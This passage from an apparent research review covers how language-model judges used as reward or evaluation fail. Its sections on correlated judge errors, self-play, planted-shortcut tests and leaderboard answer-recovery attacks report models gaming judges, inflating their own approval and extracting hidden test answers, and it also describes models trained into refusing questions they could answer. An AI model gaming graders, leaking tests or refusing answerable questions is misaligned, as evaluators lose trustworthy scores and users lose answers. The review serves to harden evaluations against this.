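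Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On ResearchQA, the 8B model fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 without dropout. The advantage persisted when Yang and colleagues extended the 8B runs to two full passes through the training data. But the run without dropout peaked at 67.5 near step 200, and stopping it there would have helped much more than dropout did. Dropout is therefore most useful to a developer that has no reference judge for deciding when to stop.

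The medical gains may be due to chance. Yang and colleagues ran nearly every setting only once, but they ran the 4B medical model with 50% dropout twice, and the two runs averaged 26.2 and 23.1. The second was no better than the run without dropout. The science results are more convincing, because all six dropout runs beat the run without dropout for the same model size, and the gains at 8B were 6.4 and 7.0 points.

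Dropout does not change the average target, so it is not obvious why it should help. Yang and colleagues show that if each criterion has the same chance of staying, an answer's expected lead over its group is a fixed fraction of its lead on the full rubric. They suggest that the added noise matters. Suppose two answers each lead by 10 points, one through a single criterion worth 10 and the other through ten criteria worth 1 each. If each criterion independently has a 50% chance of being dropped, both leads average 5, but the standard deviation is 5 for the first and only 1.6 for the second. This noise may slow learning that depends on one criterion, though Yang and colleagues call this an intuition, not an established mechanism.

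GRPO's rescaling may also contribute. For example, an answer might use a trick to gain 10 points on one criterion but lose 6 across many small ones, so it leads by 4 on the full rubric. With half the criteria dropped, it leads by about 7 when the trick's criterion stays and trails by about 3 when it doesn't. In a group where this is the only difference between answers, rescaling makes the lead and the deficit equally large, so the trick gets no reward on average.

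Dropout works less well when a rubric has redundant criteria. If three criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of staying, all three are dropped only one time in eight, and the trick still earns some points the rest of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similarly worded criteria as a block. This raised the reference score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points, although the largest gain again came from the 4B medical model, where ordinary dropout had done better in an earlier pair of runs. A pool of judges has the same weakness if several of them are nearly identical.

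Changing the criteria also doesn't correct the judge that applies them. Under 50% dropout, at step 600 on the science questions, the training judge credited the 8B model with about 88% of the criteria, but the reference judge accepted only 53%. Dropout doesn't fix a badly written criterion either, because the criterion still counts whenever it is drawn. *RubricArmor* (2026) makes this objection and proposes correcting the rubric before training, which a developer could combine with dropout.

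## What if all the judges in the pool make the same mistakes?

An agent that faces randomly drawn judges can still learn what they reward on average, and a trick that every judge rewards works no matter which one the evaluator draws. Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes, and language models from different companies often make the same ones.

### How many judges is a panel worth?

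Suppose J judges make errors of similar size, and r is the average correlation between two judges' errors. If r is 0, one judge's mistakes give no hint of another's, and if r is 1, all the judges err together. If one judge's error has variance σ², the panel's average error has variance

σ²(1 + (J − 1)r) / J

The average of *n* independent judges would have variance σ²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

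n = J / (1 + (J − 1)r)

However many judges join the panel, this number never exceeds 1/r.

| Average correlation | 3 judges | 5 judges | 9 judges | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 9.0 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| 0.391 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

The correlation of 0.391 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 pairs of sentences. Each judge decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. The nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, calculated as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391). They all agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of these, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. The panel's majority was right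 on 72.0% of all pairs, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%.

Some of these errors may be defensible readings, because a third of the pairs came from those people disagreed on most. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number was still 2.7. It was 2.0 on RewardBench, a test in which judges choose the better of two answers. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference, and asking the judges to reason first raised the correlation to 0.456. Randomizing the judges' prompts is therefore unlikely to reduce shared errors much.

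A larger panel at Amazon gave a similar result. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) used 21 configurations, seven models with three prompts each, to check whether product descriptions supported particular claims, such as that a laptop stand was silver. Errors correlated at 0.53 between configurations from the same model family and at 0.34 across families. The overall average was 0.36, which made the 21 configurations equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. By the same formula, seven models with one prompt each would be equivalent to 2.3, so the other 14 configurations added very little.

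A panel worth 2.6 votes can still be useful. Amazon's panel was right on 95% of products, compared with 92% for its best single configuration. But the 95% may overstate the panel's accuracy, because for 89% of products the reference label was one the panel had already agreed with.

### Why agreement cannot reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, divide each judge's error into a part *c* that all the judges share and a part *u* that is the judge's own. If the parts are independent,

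variance of the panel's average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

average disagreement among judges = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J

Disagreement here is the average squared distance between a judge's score and the panel's mean. Averaging reduces only the part of the error that differs between judges, and disagreement measures only that part. Judges who agree closely may therefore be right, or may all be making the same mistake.

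Suppose three judges each give an answer 8 out of 10. The answer may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 5 and all three judges overrated it. The scores are the same in both cases, so the evaluator can't tell which is true from the scores alone and needs outside information about the answer's quality.

The risk also grows with the number of answers an agent can try. If the agent writes K answers to a question and submits the one the panel scores highest, Afrin and Shihab prove that the panel overrates it on average by at most

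√(2v ln K)

where *v* is the variance of the panel's average error. This leaves out any error that affects all answers to a question equally, since such an error cannot change which answer wins. Going from 10 answers to 10,000 doubles the limit.

Because *v* in the formula equals σ² divided by the effective number of judges, an agent must try more answers to reach a given limit when that number is higher. If it needs 10 answers with one judge, it needs about 150 with nine judges whose errors correlate at 0.391, and a billion with nine independent judges.

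The proof assumes that extreme errors are no more common than in a normal distribution, and that the pattern of errors stays the same while the agent searches. Training can break the second assumption, because the model learns to write more of the answers that the judges overrate.

In a small test with real models, Afrin and Shihab used five learned scorers to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems. At least one answer was correct for 44 of the problems. Averaging the scores led to a correct choice on 12 of those 44, compared with about 9 for a typical single scorer. More elaborate ways of combining the scores did not reliably beat the plain average. Kohli similarly found that better voting rules closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

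### Self-play on mathematics

Zhou tested what happens when a model trains on its own judgments, a method called self-play. In each round, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters wrote four answers to each of 128 school mathematics problems, judged them without seeing the correct answer and then trained on those judgments. Over two rounds, the model's approval of its own answers on 1,319 test problems rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while its accuracy stayed near 0.20. When Zhou used an answer key instead of the judge, accuracy rose by 3 points and approval did not inflate.

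Zhou then gave the same answers to judges that had not been used in the training. The table shows the share of wrong answers each judge accepted in one of the three runs.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (the model itself) | 65% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| All three unanimously | 44% | 55% |
| Qwen3 14B (not on the panel) | 57% | 77% |

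A panel that accepted an answer only if all three judges approved it still passed 55% of the wrong answers, and the average over the three runs was 65%. Shared errors weakened this panel even before training, when it accepted 44% of the wrong answers. Independent judges with the same individual acceptance rates would all have accepted only 24%. After training, the other two judges accepted 97% of the wrong answers that Llama accepted, so the panel was hardly stricter than Llama alone.

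Training on the panel's unanimous verdict raised the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41% to 73% on a smaller set of 128 problems. The share accepted by Qwen3 14B, which was not part of the reward, rose from 56% to 85%.

Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by preventing the model from reasoning before it answered. With reasoning allowed, accuracy was 76% to 88%, and approval exceeded it by only 9 to 13 points after training. The gap can never be larger than the share of wrong answers, so the danger is greatest on tasks the agent usually fails. When Zhou repeated the experiment with a Gemma model, approval became inflated in only three of five runs.

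Answers fitted to one judge also vary in how well they transfer to another. In Wang's experiments, answers fitted to Qwen judges with 3 and 7 billion parameters had a fooled fraction of only 0.07 to 0.36 on a Llama judge, and answers fitted to the 1.5B Qwen judge hardly fooled the Llama judge. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, by contrast, answers fitted to one judge also scored well on a public benchmark with a different judge. A score that holds up under a new judge may therefore only reflect a weakness that both judges share.

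### A doubt that five judges shared

Judges can also share a tendency to reject good answers. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained two models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer trivia questions or say "I don't know". A model earned 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one and 0.5 for saying "I don't know". With lenient judges, the models learned to guess every time, so Yue and Vance also tested strict judges that accepted only 35% of the original model's answers.

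At that setting, the judges doubted correct answers about the capitals of states that no longer exist, such as Yugoslavia. The model correctly answered a question about such a capital in only 12 of the 750 training questions, and a majority vote of five judges rejected 10 or 11 of those 12 answers. On new questions, the trained Qwen model then refused to name 85% of the former-state capitals it had known before training, and the Llama model refused 95%. For present-day capitals, Qwen refused only 14% and Llama 4%.

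Strictness alone accounts for part of this. When Yue and Vance added random rejections to an answer key until the models declined to answer as often as they did under the strict judges, the models refused 19% and 50% of the former-state capitals. But a more direct test points to the 12 answers. They copied one judge's verdicts and changed only those on the 12. The Llama model refused 31% of the former-state capitals when none of the 12 were rejected and 97% when all of them were.

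Drawing the judges at random should cause the same loss, although the study did not try it. Four of the strict judges, used one at a time to train the Llama model, each rejected between 8 and 11 of the 12 answers. A judge drawn at random from these four would accept such an answer about 21% of the time, so a correct answer would earn 0.21 on average, while "I don't know" would earn 0.5.

The models could still name the capitals. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", models trained under the four individual judges gave the right answer for at least 90% of the capitals they had refused to name. The models refused less often on other kinds of question, so accuracy and the overall refusal rate did not reveal the problem. Yue and Vance therefore recommend checking a judge before training by counting its rejections for each kind of question, using answers that the untrained model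 gives consistently.

By contrast, a judge's mistakes about individual answers mostly did not carry over to new questions. On the training questions, a judge approved its own student's wrong answers 34 points more often than other judges did. On new questions, the gap was only 3 points.

### Adding judges with different errors

The evidence is mixed on whether replacing a judge with one from another company helps. In the Amazon study, three model families with one prompt each were right on 91.8% of products, compared with 89.9% for one family with three prompts. Kohli found much less benefit. The average error correlation was about 0.44 for two models from the same developer and 0.39 for two from different developers. The most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different developers and had a correlation of 0.60. Keeping only the most accurate judge from each family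 lowered the effective number of judges from 2.2 to 1.9.

In the Amazon study, same-family judges were a single model with different prompts, while in Kohli's they were different models from the same developer. Together, the studies suggest that adding a different model to the pool helps more than adding a new prompt, but that choosing one from a different developer adds little by itself. So an evaluator should measure how a candidate judge's errors correlate with those of the existing pool, using questions with known answers.

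Adding one judge with unrelated errors would help more than adding any number of similar judges. If a tenth judge were as accurate as Kohli's nine but its errors were unrelated to theirs, giving it about 31% of the weight would raise the effective number of judges from 2.2 to 3.2. Adding more judges like the original nine could not raise it above 2.6. It is an open question whether any current language model comes close to being that tenth judge.

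A new judge may also favour some of the agents. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four families of open-weight models judge one another's answers in pairs. Each family scored 3.4 to 8.4 points higher with its own judge than with the other three. Changing the panel's composition altered 18.5% of the pairwise results compared with a panel that represented all four families equally. Much of the effect correlated with how easily a judge could predict the text, so judges may simply prefer familiar writing. The judges also picked a different winner in 55% of cases when the two answers swapped places, so the study averaged both orders to cancel this out.

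### A judge that answers first

Zhou found a much larger improvement by making the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the model's. The 4B Qwen judge then accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when it was told to recalculate the answer and reject the model's if uncertain. The model's answer was visible in both cases. Zhou concludes that the judge could already solve the problems, but that seeing the model's answer had biased its judgment. The same change also improved a Llama judge, which then accepted 3.5% of wrong answers.

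If the judge works out its answer independently and accepts only an exact match, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so its false acceptance rate cannot exceed its own error rate on those problems. The Qwen judge solved 93% of the problems, so the limit is about 7%.

The method also worked during training. When Zhou repeated the self-play with a judge that solved each problem without seeing the model's answer, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs. However, the model's accuracy at mathematics stayed about the same.

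This remedy requires a judge that can do the task. On programming problems, Zhou had judges choose the best of 16 programs and measured the gap between their approval and the results of hidden tests. Answering first reduced the gap for an 8B judge from 38 points to 23, but increased it for a 1.7B judge from 59 to 64. The task also needs a final answer that the judge can compare with its own, which essays and advice don't have.

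*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) reports that an ordinary judge accepted 90 of 96 faulty candidates in one run of a programming task and 93 of 96 in another, but accepted none when it had to answer the task itself first. On a task that the judge answered wrongly, however, the candidates in one run converged on its mistake. A smaller judge solved a task that the frontier judge had failed and was harder to game on that task, so rotating judges may still help when each of them answers first.

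### Answer keys and human checks

The judges' shared preferences don't affect an answer key. In the trivia study, models trained with an answer key refused at most 2% of questions about the capitals of former states when they knew the answer. Even a few correct answers can help, as Rentschler and Roberts found when they showed their evaluator the answers to 1% of the questions.

However, answer keys can also contain systematic errors. On NQ-open, a set of questions that people typed into a search engine, the key rejected 37% to 39% of answers that a separate audit judged correct, because they did not match its short reference answers. The Llama model trained with this key declined to answer 70% of new questions, and four of the six Qwen runs ended with a model that answered "I don't know" to every question.

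When there is no answer key, Yue and Vance suggest judging a model's answers by their consistency. They sampled 32 answers to each question from the untrained model and treated an answer as correct if at least 20 samples agreed on it. Models trained this way scored 0.2 points lower on a 100-point scale than those trained with a key, and refused about one in ten questions about the capitals of former states. The method did worse for one of the six combinations of model and question set, where the untrained model was often confidently wrong. An evaluator therefore still needs some questions with known answers to choose the agreement threshold.

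Human reviewers can provide an outside check on open-ended tasks if they also look at cases where the judges agree. Many evaluators save money by sending reviewers only the cases where the judges disagree, but this can never uncover an error that all the judges share. If 9% of a panel's unanimous verdicts are wrong, as in Kohli's experiment, a random sample of 32 of them has a 95% chance of including at least one error. If only 1% are wrong, the sample has to be about 300 for the same chance.

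*BAITBENCH (2026)* tests whether agents take shortcuts planted in machine learning tasks. Its two judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, agreed on 93.6% of runs. People labelled 31 cases, most of them difficult. The judges had given the same clear verdict in 23 of these, and people confirmed it in 18 of those 23. The judges are probably right more often on ordinary cases, but their agreement did not guarantee a correct verdict.

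At Amazon, an expert reviewed all 1,416 products on which the panel had contradicted the original label, and 400 of the 11,310 on which it had agreed. The expert overturned 3% of the 400 and none of the 100 on which the panel was unanimous. That is well below Kohli's 9.1%, but these unanimous verdicts also matched a label from the process that had generated the product descriptions, so they already had some outside support. Finding no errors in 100 cases is also consistent with a true error rate of up to about 3%.

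Human labels contain errors too. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, two trained annotators gave the same verdict on only 266 of 400 pairs of answers. Afrin and Shihab show that random mistakes in a single reference look exactly like an error shared by the whole panel, because they change the gap between the reference and every judge's score by the same amount. Using two references with unrelated errors, such as an answer key and a person, can distinguish reference mistakes from shared judge errors. Afrin and Shihab calculate that a precise estimate would need about 100,000 pairs of answers, while their audit had 80.

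## What has rotation done where people are inspected and audited?

Governments and sports federations have long rotated their inspectors, auditors and judges to keep them honest, so there is field evidence of the effects. Here the agent is the restaurant, factory, company or skater, and the judge is the inspector, auditor or scorer.

### Restaurant inspectors in Florida

In *A Tale of Repetition*, Jin and Lee (2014) studied Florida restaurant inspection records from 2003 to 2010. Inspectors new to a restaurant reported 12.7% to 17.5% more violations than inspectors on their second visit. The gap was wider when the previous inspector had visited the restaurant more often.

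Jin and Lee attribute part of the gap to differences between inspectors in strictness and in what they look for. If one inspector always checks the fridges, a restaurant learns to keep them cold, and a successor who always checks the hand basins finds faults that have been there for years. An agent that has adapted to one AI judge is in the same position. The rest of the gap comes from the fresh eyes that new inspectors bring to a first visit. That effect has no obvious counterpart in a language model judge that keeps no memory of earlier answers.

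The records contain only what inspectors wrote down, so the extra violations may be real problems that the previous inspector had stopped noticing, or trivial ones that he was right to ignore. Only a separate inspection of the same kitchen could settle which.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat did include a separate inspection. Factories there with a high potential for pollution must submit a yearly audit, and under the usual system each factory chooses and pays its own auditor. The rules already required rotation, because an audit firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row. But a factory that lost one lenient auditor could hire another, so auditors had a reason to build a reputation for leniency.

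Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly chose about half for a reformed system. Over two years, it made four changes:

- a random draw decided which auditor each plant had to use
- auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund instead of payment from the plant
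- engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements without warning
- in the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeat measurements earned more

The researchers also had the colleges take repeat measurements at some plants audited under the usual system. For particulates, a harmful form of air pollution, auditors there reported 7% of readings as over the legal limit, but 59% of the repeat measurements were over it. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, low enough to comply without looking suspicious. The table shows the share of particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit.

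| System | Auditors' readings | Repeat measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the usual system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The reform reduced these false reports by about 80%. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants cut the most.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading was within the limit at a reformed plant than at an ordinary one. The improvement therefore did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

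The experiment does not show how much of this came from assigning auditors at random, because all four changes were introduced together. The fixed fee was 45,000 rupees, while ordinary plants paid about 24,000 on average. That lower fee was less than the measurements cost at most plants, so a randomly assigned auditor who was paid it would have had little reason to take them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another, because a plant could bribe its assigned auditor if nobody repeated the measurements, and auditors would still win clients by being lenient if they were not assigned at random. The accuracy bonus probably had an effect of its own, since reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations just as the bonus began, but this evidence is based on timing rather than a randomized comparison.

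The failure of the three-year limit may be the most useful result for AI evaluation. A developer that decides which benchmarks to report, or pays for its own evaluation, can move from one lenient judge to the next and still satisfy a rotation rule. The direct equivalent of repeat measurements is having people check a random sample of an AI judge's verdicts.

### Rotating financial auditors

Companies also hire and pay the firms that audit their accounts, and many countries limit how long the relationship can last. In the United States, the partner who leads an audit and the partner who reviews it must both leave after five consecutive years and stay away for another five, but the company can keep the same audit firm. The European Union also limits how long the firm can stay. According to CEAOB, the committee of European audit regulators, the basic maximum is 10 years, which countries can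 extend to 20 if the company holds a public tender or to 24 if it employs more than one firm at once. Lead partners must leave after at most seven years and stay away for three, according to Accountancy Europe's *Audit Rotation 2022* (2022).

These limits make auditors more independent but less familiar with the client. A partner who has worked with the same managers for years may have become their friend, or may not want to admit that last year's procedures missed something. But that partner also knows how the business works and which figures have been wrong before, and a successor needs time to learn this.

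The largest American study found little sign that lead audit partners lose their independence within five years. Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2017), in *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation*, used confidential regulatory data on 3,333 clients of six large audit firms from 2008 to 2014, with 3,852 changes of lead partner. Their measures of audit quality included faults that inspectors found and restatements, which are corrections to a company's published accounts. On average, quality did not decline as partners approached the five-year limit. There was also little evidence that a new partner's fresh look improved it, except that companies announced more restatements in the two years after a change.

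This could mean that rotation achieves little, or that five years is short enough to prevent a decline. We can't tell which from the data, because the law removed every partner before a longer relationship could develop. Audit firms also worked to smooth the changes. New partners and their teams spent extra hours on the audit in the first year. At large clients, the extra partner hours came in the outgoing partner's last year instead, which fits reports that successors "shadow" the outgoing partner before taking over.

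Evidence from China is more favorable to rotation. *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?* (2014) counted audit adjustments, which are corrections that auditors require before a company publishes its accounts. CUHK Business School reports that the sample covered 6,341 company-years. Adjustments were more frequent in the new partner's first year, as the fresh-look theory predicts, but also in the departing partner's last year. One of the researchers told the school that departing partners have a motive to clean up the accounts before a colleague sees them. If so, part of rotation's benefit comes from the departing partner expecting a successor.

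The two studies use different measures in different legal systems, so their findings do not necessarily conflict. Gipper and colleagues point to active investors, strict oversight and the risk of lawsuits in the United States, any of which may keep an auditor careful without rotation.

A change of audit firm is more disruptive than a change of partner. In the American data, which included 431 changes of firm, new firms were more likely to report serious weaknesses in the client's financial controls in their first year. This may be a benefit of having a new auditor examine the company. But regulators were also more likely to find faults in the new firm's audit. Companies may have switched because they were already in trouble, so the switch did not necessarily cause either result.

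Bell, Causholli and Knechel (2015), in *Audit Firm Tenure, Non-Audit Services, and Internal Assessments of Audit Quality*, also found that first-year audits received lower marks, even though auditors put more effort into them than into later ones. They used one large firm's internal reviews of its work, which covered 265 audits according to the University of Kentucky's *Have you kept your auditor too long*. Quality soon improved. At privately held clients, it fell when the relationship became very long, but at companies registered with the US securities regulator, high-quality audits were most likely after a very long relationship. A single limit for every client would therefore remove some auditors when their audits are most likely to be high-quality.

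Researchers disagree about whether changing the audit firm adds anything to changing the partner. *Empirical Evidence on Audit Quality under a Dual Mandatory Auditor Rotation Rule* studied a setting that required both, and found that a new partner improved quality but a new firm brought no further improvement. Federsel (2024), in *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations*, looked at which risks European auditors highlight in their reports, and found a fresh-look effect mainly when the firm changed. He suggests that partners in the same firm follow its standard procedures. AI evaluators face a similar choice between rewording a judge's prompt and replacing the model. Kohli found that rewording barely changed the judges' shared errors, which supports replacing the model.

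Rotation achieves less when there are few possible replacements. ECMI's *Study on the Audit Directive* concludes that the European reform made auditors more independent, but that the four largest firms kept their high market share. Companies often invited smaller firms to bid, but these firms were less likely to take part when the company was more complex. Many large companies therefore replace one of the four largest firms with another.

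### Anonymous judges in figure skating

Figure skating combined random selection of judges with secrecy. Scientific American's *Figure Skating Scoring Found to Leave Too Much to Chance* describes the system that the International Skating Union introduced in 2004, after a vote-fixing scandal at the 2002 Winter Olympics. Twelve judges scored each performance anonymously, and a computer randomly chose nine whose marks would count. It then dropped the highest and lowest marks in each category and averaged the rest.

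Randomly choosing nine of the twelve judges could not reduce the average effect of a biased judge, as with randomly drawn AI judges, and it made the result depend partly on luck. If the judges' views of the gap between two skaters have a standard deviation of 3 points, the random choice shifts the gap by about half a point either way, which could decide a close contest.

Anonymity had a clearer purpose, which was to stop judges who traded votes from checking that their partners had kept the bargain. But it also stopped outsiders from checking individual judges for bias. In *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?*, the economist Eric Zitzewitz (2014) measured how much a skater gained from having a compatriot on the panel, whether through that judge's own favouritism or through traded votes, and found that the advantage rose slightly after the reform. The union introduced anonymity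 along with changes to the scoring scale and the selection of marks, so the rise cannot be attributed to anonymity alone, but the combined changes clearly did not remove national bias.

The union began naming judges again in the 2016–17 season. BuzzFeed News' *The Edge* then compared each judge's marks with the average of the rest of the panel and found that judges gave skaters from their own country 3.4 extra points on average across more than 1,600 performances. An extra 3.4 points from one of nine judges raises the panel's plain average by only about 0.4 points.

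*Taste or Strategy?* (2026) finds that judges' extra marks for compatriots have since fallen, by 44–51% over ten seasons. The two sharp drops, in 2018/19 and 2021/22, coincided with penalties for biased judges and with the union's decision to step up statistical screening of their marks. The timing suggests that checking individual judges reduced bias where anonymous random selection had not, though other changes in those seasons may have contributed.

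The same study finds signs that judges' bias was partly strategic and partly a preference for their compatriots. Judges favoured their compatriots more when close rivals also had a compatriot on the panel, and more still when the rivals' compatriots had a record of biased judging. Judges on a panel can therefore increase one another's bias, an effect missing from a simple average of their separate biases.

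The bias of a panel also depends on who chooses the pool of judges. Biased judges were more likely to go to the Olympics in skating, where national federations chose them, but less likely in ski jumping, where a central body did. Drawing judges at random does little to correct this if the contestants' own federations have filled the pool.

### From human judges to language models

A language model used as a judge has no fee to lose and forms no friendship with the agent. If its weights and instructions stay the same, it is no more lenient with the hundredth submission than it would have been with the first. But the agent can learn the judge's weaknesses, as Wang's small models did when they learned to fool frozen judges. Audit laws use rotation to keep auditors from growing lenient, whereas rotating model judges can help by giving the agent less opportunity to learn any one judge's weaknesses.

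The Chinese study found a benefit in a departing auditor's last year, but this should not carry over to judge models, which have no reputation to protect when a replacement arrives. A planned change of judge would affect only the developer's behaviour in advance, if anyone's.

National bias in skating has a closer parallel in AI evaluation, where Awuni and colleagues found that each family of models scored higher with a judge from the same family. Skating's experience suggests that evaluators should record which judge gave which score and test for this favouritism, rather than rely on a random draw of judges to dilute it.

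Inexperience may do more harm with AI judges. A new auditor can recover from a poor first year by learning the client's business, but a frozen model that marks a task badly in its first month will mark it just as badly a year later unless the evaluator corrects it. A new judge's standards may also differ from its predecessor's. In Wang's experiments, replacing the smallest Qwen judge with the largest before training would have cut one model's score by 21 points, even though the model had not changed. An evaluator can prepare for the change of judge, much as audit firms do, by having the incoming judge mark the same answers as the outgoing one, including some with known correct marks, before its scores count.

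## How often should questions and judges be changed?

An evaluator has to change its questions or judges often enough to keep agents from overfitting to them, without paying for replacements it doesn't need. When to change them depends more on how often agents have used the test and how much each use reveals than on how many months have passed.

### How many submissions can a hidden test survive?

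A developer can learn the answers to a test without seeing the questions, even if it receives only an overall score. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a way to do this when the answers are yes or no. The developer submits many random lists of answers, keeps the lists that score at least 50%, and then answers each question the way most of those lists did. The lists it keeps are right slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote combines these small advantages.

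The table shows roughly how many points this adds on a test of 1,000 questions where guessing scores 50% on average. The middle column shows how much luck alone raises the reported score if the developer submits that many guessing models and reports the best result.

| Submissions | Best of the guessing models | Majority vote of the lists kept |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | +2 | +2 |
| 100 | +4 | +7 |
| 1,000 | +5 | +21 |

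Luck adds little to the score after the first hundred submissions, but the attack keeps raising it. A capable model could use the same method on only the questions it answers with low confidence.

Blum and Hardt's defence, the Ladder, is a leaderboard that shows a new score only if it beats the developer's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. The developer then learns nothing from most lists of random answers, and each improvement makes the next one less likely. The version they recommend for real competitions sets the margin at one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best.

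With *k* submissions and *n* questions, an ordinary leaderboard's error can grow in proportion to √(k/n). Blum and Hardt prove that the Ladder's error grows no faster than about (log k / n)<sup>1/3</sup>. Going from 10 submissions to 1,000 therefore multiplies the possible error by 10 on an ordinary leaderboard, but by less than 1.5 on the Ladder. When Blum and Hardt simulated the attack on 4,000 hidden answers, the Ladder's error stayed within the range expected from chance alone.

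The guarantee assumes that each participant has one account. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), keeping the same error for a participant with ten accounts takes about ten times as many questions. In AI evaluation, private variants that a developer submits under different names are extra accounts. The Ladder also keeps showing the old score when a new version is worse than the last one, which is acceptable in a contest but not for a customer deciding whether to upgrade.

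*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a way to protect a hidden set of questions by using a public set alongside it. The evaluator scores each model on both sets. If the two scores are close, say within 4 points, the developer receives only the public score, which the developer already knew. If they are further apart, the developer receives the hidden score with random noise added, which uses one unit of a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the evaluator stops answering and needs a new hidden set. The method also adds noise to the threshold for closeness so that the developer cannot learn its exact value.

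In theory, a hidden set protected in this way can answer an enormous number of queries, as long as few of them reveal a gap. But the guarantee has very large constants. For 1,000 queries, a budget of 10 and a 95% chance that every error stays below 5 points, the theorem requires about 70 million hidden questions. Dwork and colleagues do not intend these values for direct use, and 10,000 hidden examples were enough in their simulation, where an analyst built a classifier from 500 of 10,000 meaningless features, chosen partly by checking each one against the hidden set. No classifier could truly be right more than 50% of the time, but this one scored over 63% on the ordinary hidden set, while the protected set gave a valid estimate.

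### Years of reuse on ImageNet and Kaggle

Researchers who looked for this damage in practice found much less of it. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small labelled images that researchers had used for years to compare models. For *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) built a new test set, following the original procedure as closely as possible. Accuracy fell by 4% to 10% for a broad range of models. Recht and colleagues attribute the drop to small differences between the old and new images rather than to overfitting, because newer models lost less accuracy than older ones even though their designers had had more time to adapt to the old test.

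*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) reports the same pattern on ImageNet, a larger image collection. The models ranked in almost the same order on the new test as on the old one, and each one-point gain on the old test corresponded to a gain of more than one point on the new test.

Kaggle, a site that hosts machine learning competitions, ranks participants publicly during a contest but decides the winner on separate data that it uses only once. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs et al., compared the two rankings in over a hundred competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Blum and Hardt suggest this is because participants who look at the score only to see whether they have clearly improved are, in effect, following the Ladder's rule voluntarily.

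These results come from an earlier period of machine learning, and the conditions behind them often no longer hold. Image researchers kept the test images out of their training data, whereas language models learn from text gathered across the internet. OpenAI found that three language models could reproduce parts of SWE-bench Verified. In a Kaggle contest that Blum and Hardt examined, 200 teams made about nine valid submissions each and received one score per submission. The *EdgeBench* agent that reconstructed hidden values had far more attempts and more detailed feedback.

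The older studies support reusing a test if its questions stay hidden, developers see only an overall score, and each developer makes few submissions. They do not support reusing public questions or allowing an automated agent unlimited submissions. Kaggle's second data set is a sensible precaution in either case, because developers cannot adapt to a test that the evaluator uses only once.

### What repeated rounds reveal

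Even if no answers leak, developers gradually learn what kinds of work the evaluator tests. In the one-round game described earlier, a developer that doesn't know the evaluator's list of tasks spreads its effort across tasks. Truong and colleagues extend the game to many rounds, in which the developer sees each round's tasks once the scores are out.

They assume that the developer starts with the right beliefs about which tasks matter to society. If F tasks exist, it gives these beliefs as much weight as F observations. After the evaluator has revealed *m* tasks, the developer's belief is a weighted average of what it has seen and what it believed at the start. The weight on what it has seen is

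m / (m + F)

This weight limits how far the developer can have shifted towards the evaluator's incomplete list. With 400 tasks in existence, it grows as follows.

| Tasks revealed per round | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 20% |
| 4 | 9% | 50% |
| 16 | 29% | 80% |
| 64 | 62% | 94% |

The shape of this curve is more informative than its level. One theorem by Truong and colleagues multiplies the weight by four times the largest possible difference in score on a task, while another leaves this factor out. A leakage of 50% therefore doesn't mean society loses half of what it could have had. The percentages also depend on how finely one divides the work into tasks. If "coding" is split into ten tasks, F rises and the same test seems to leak less.

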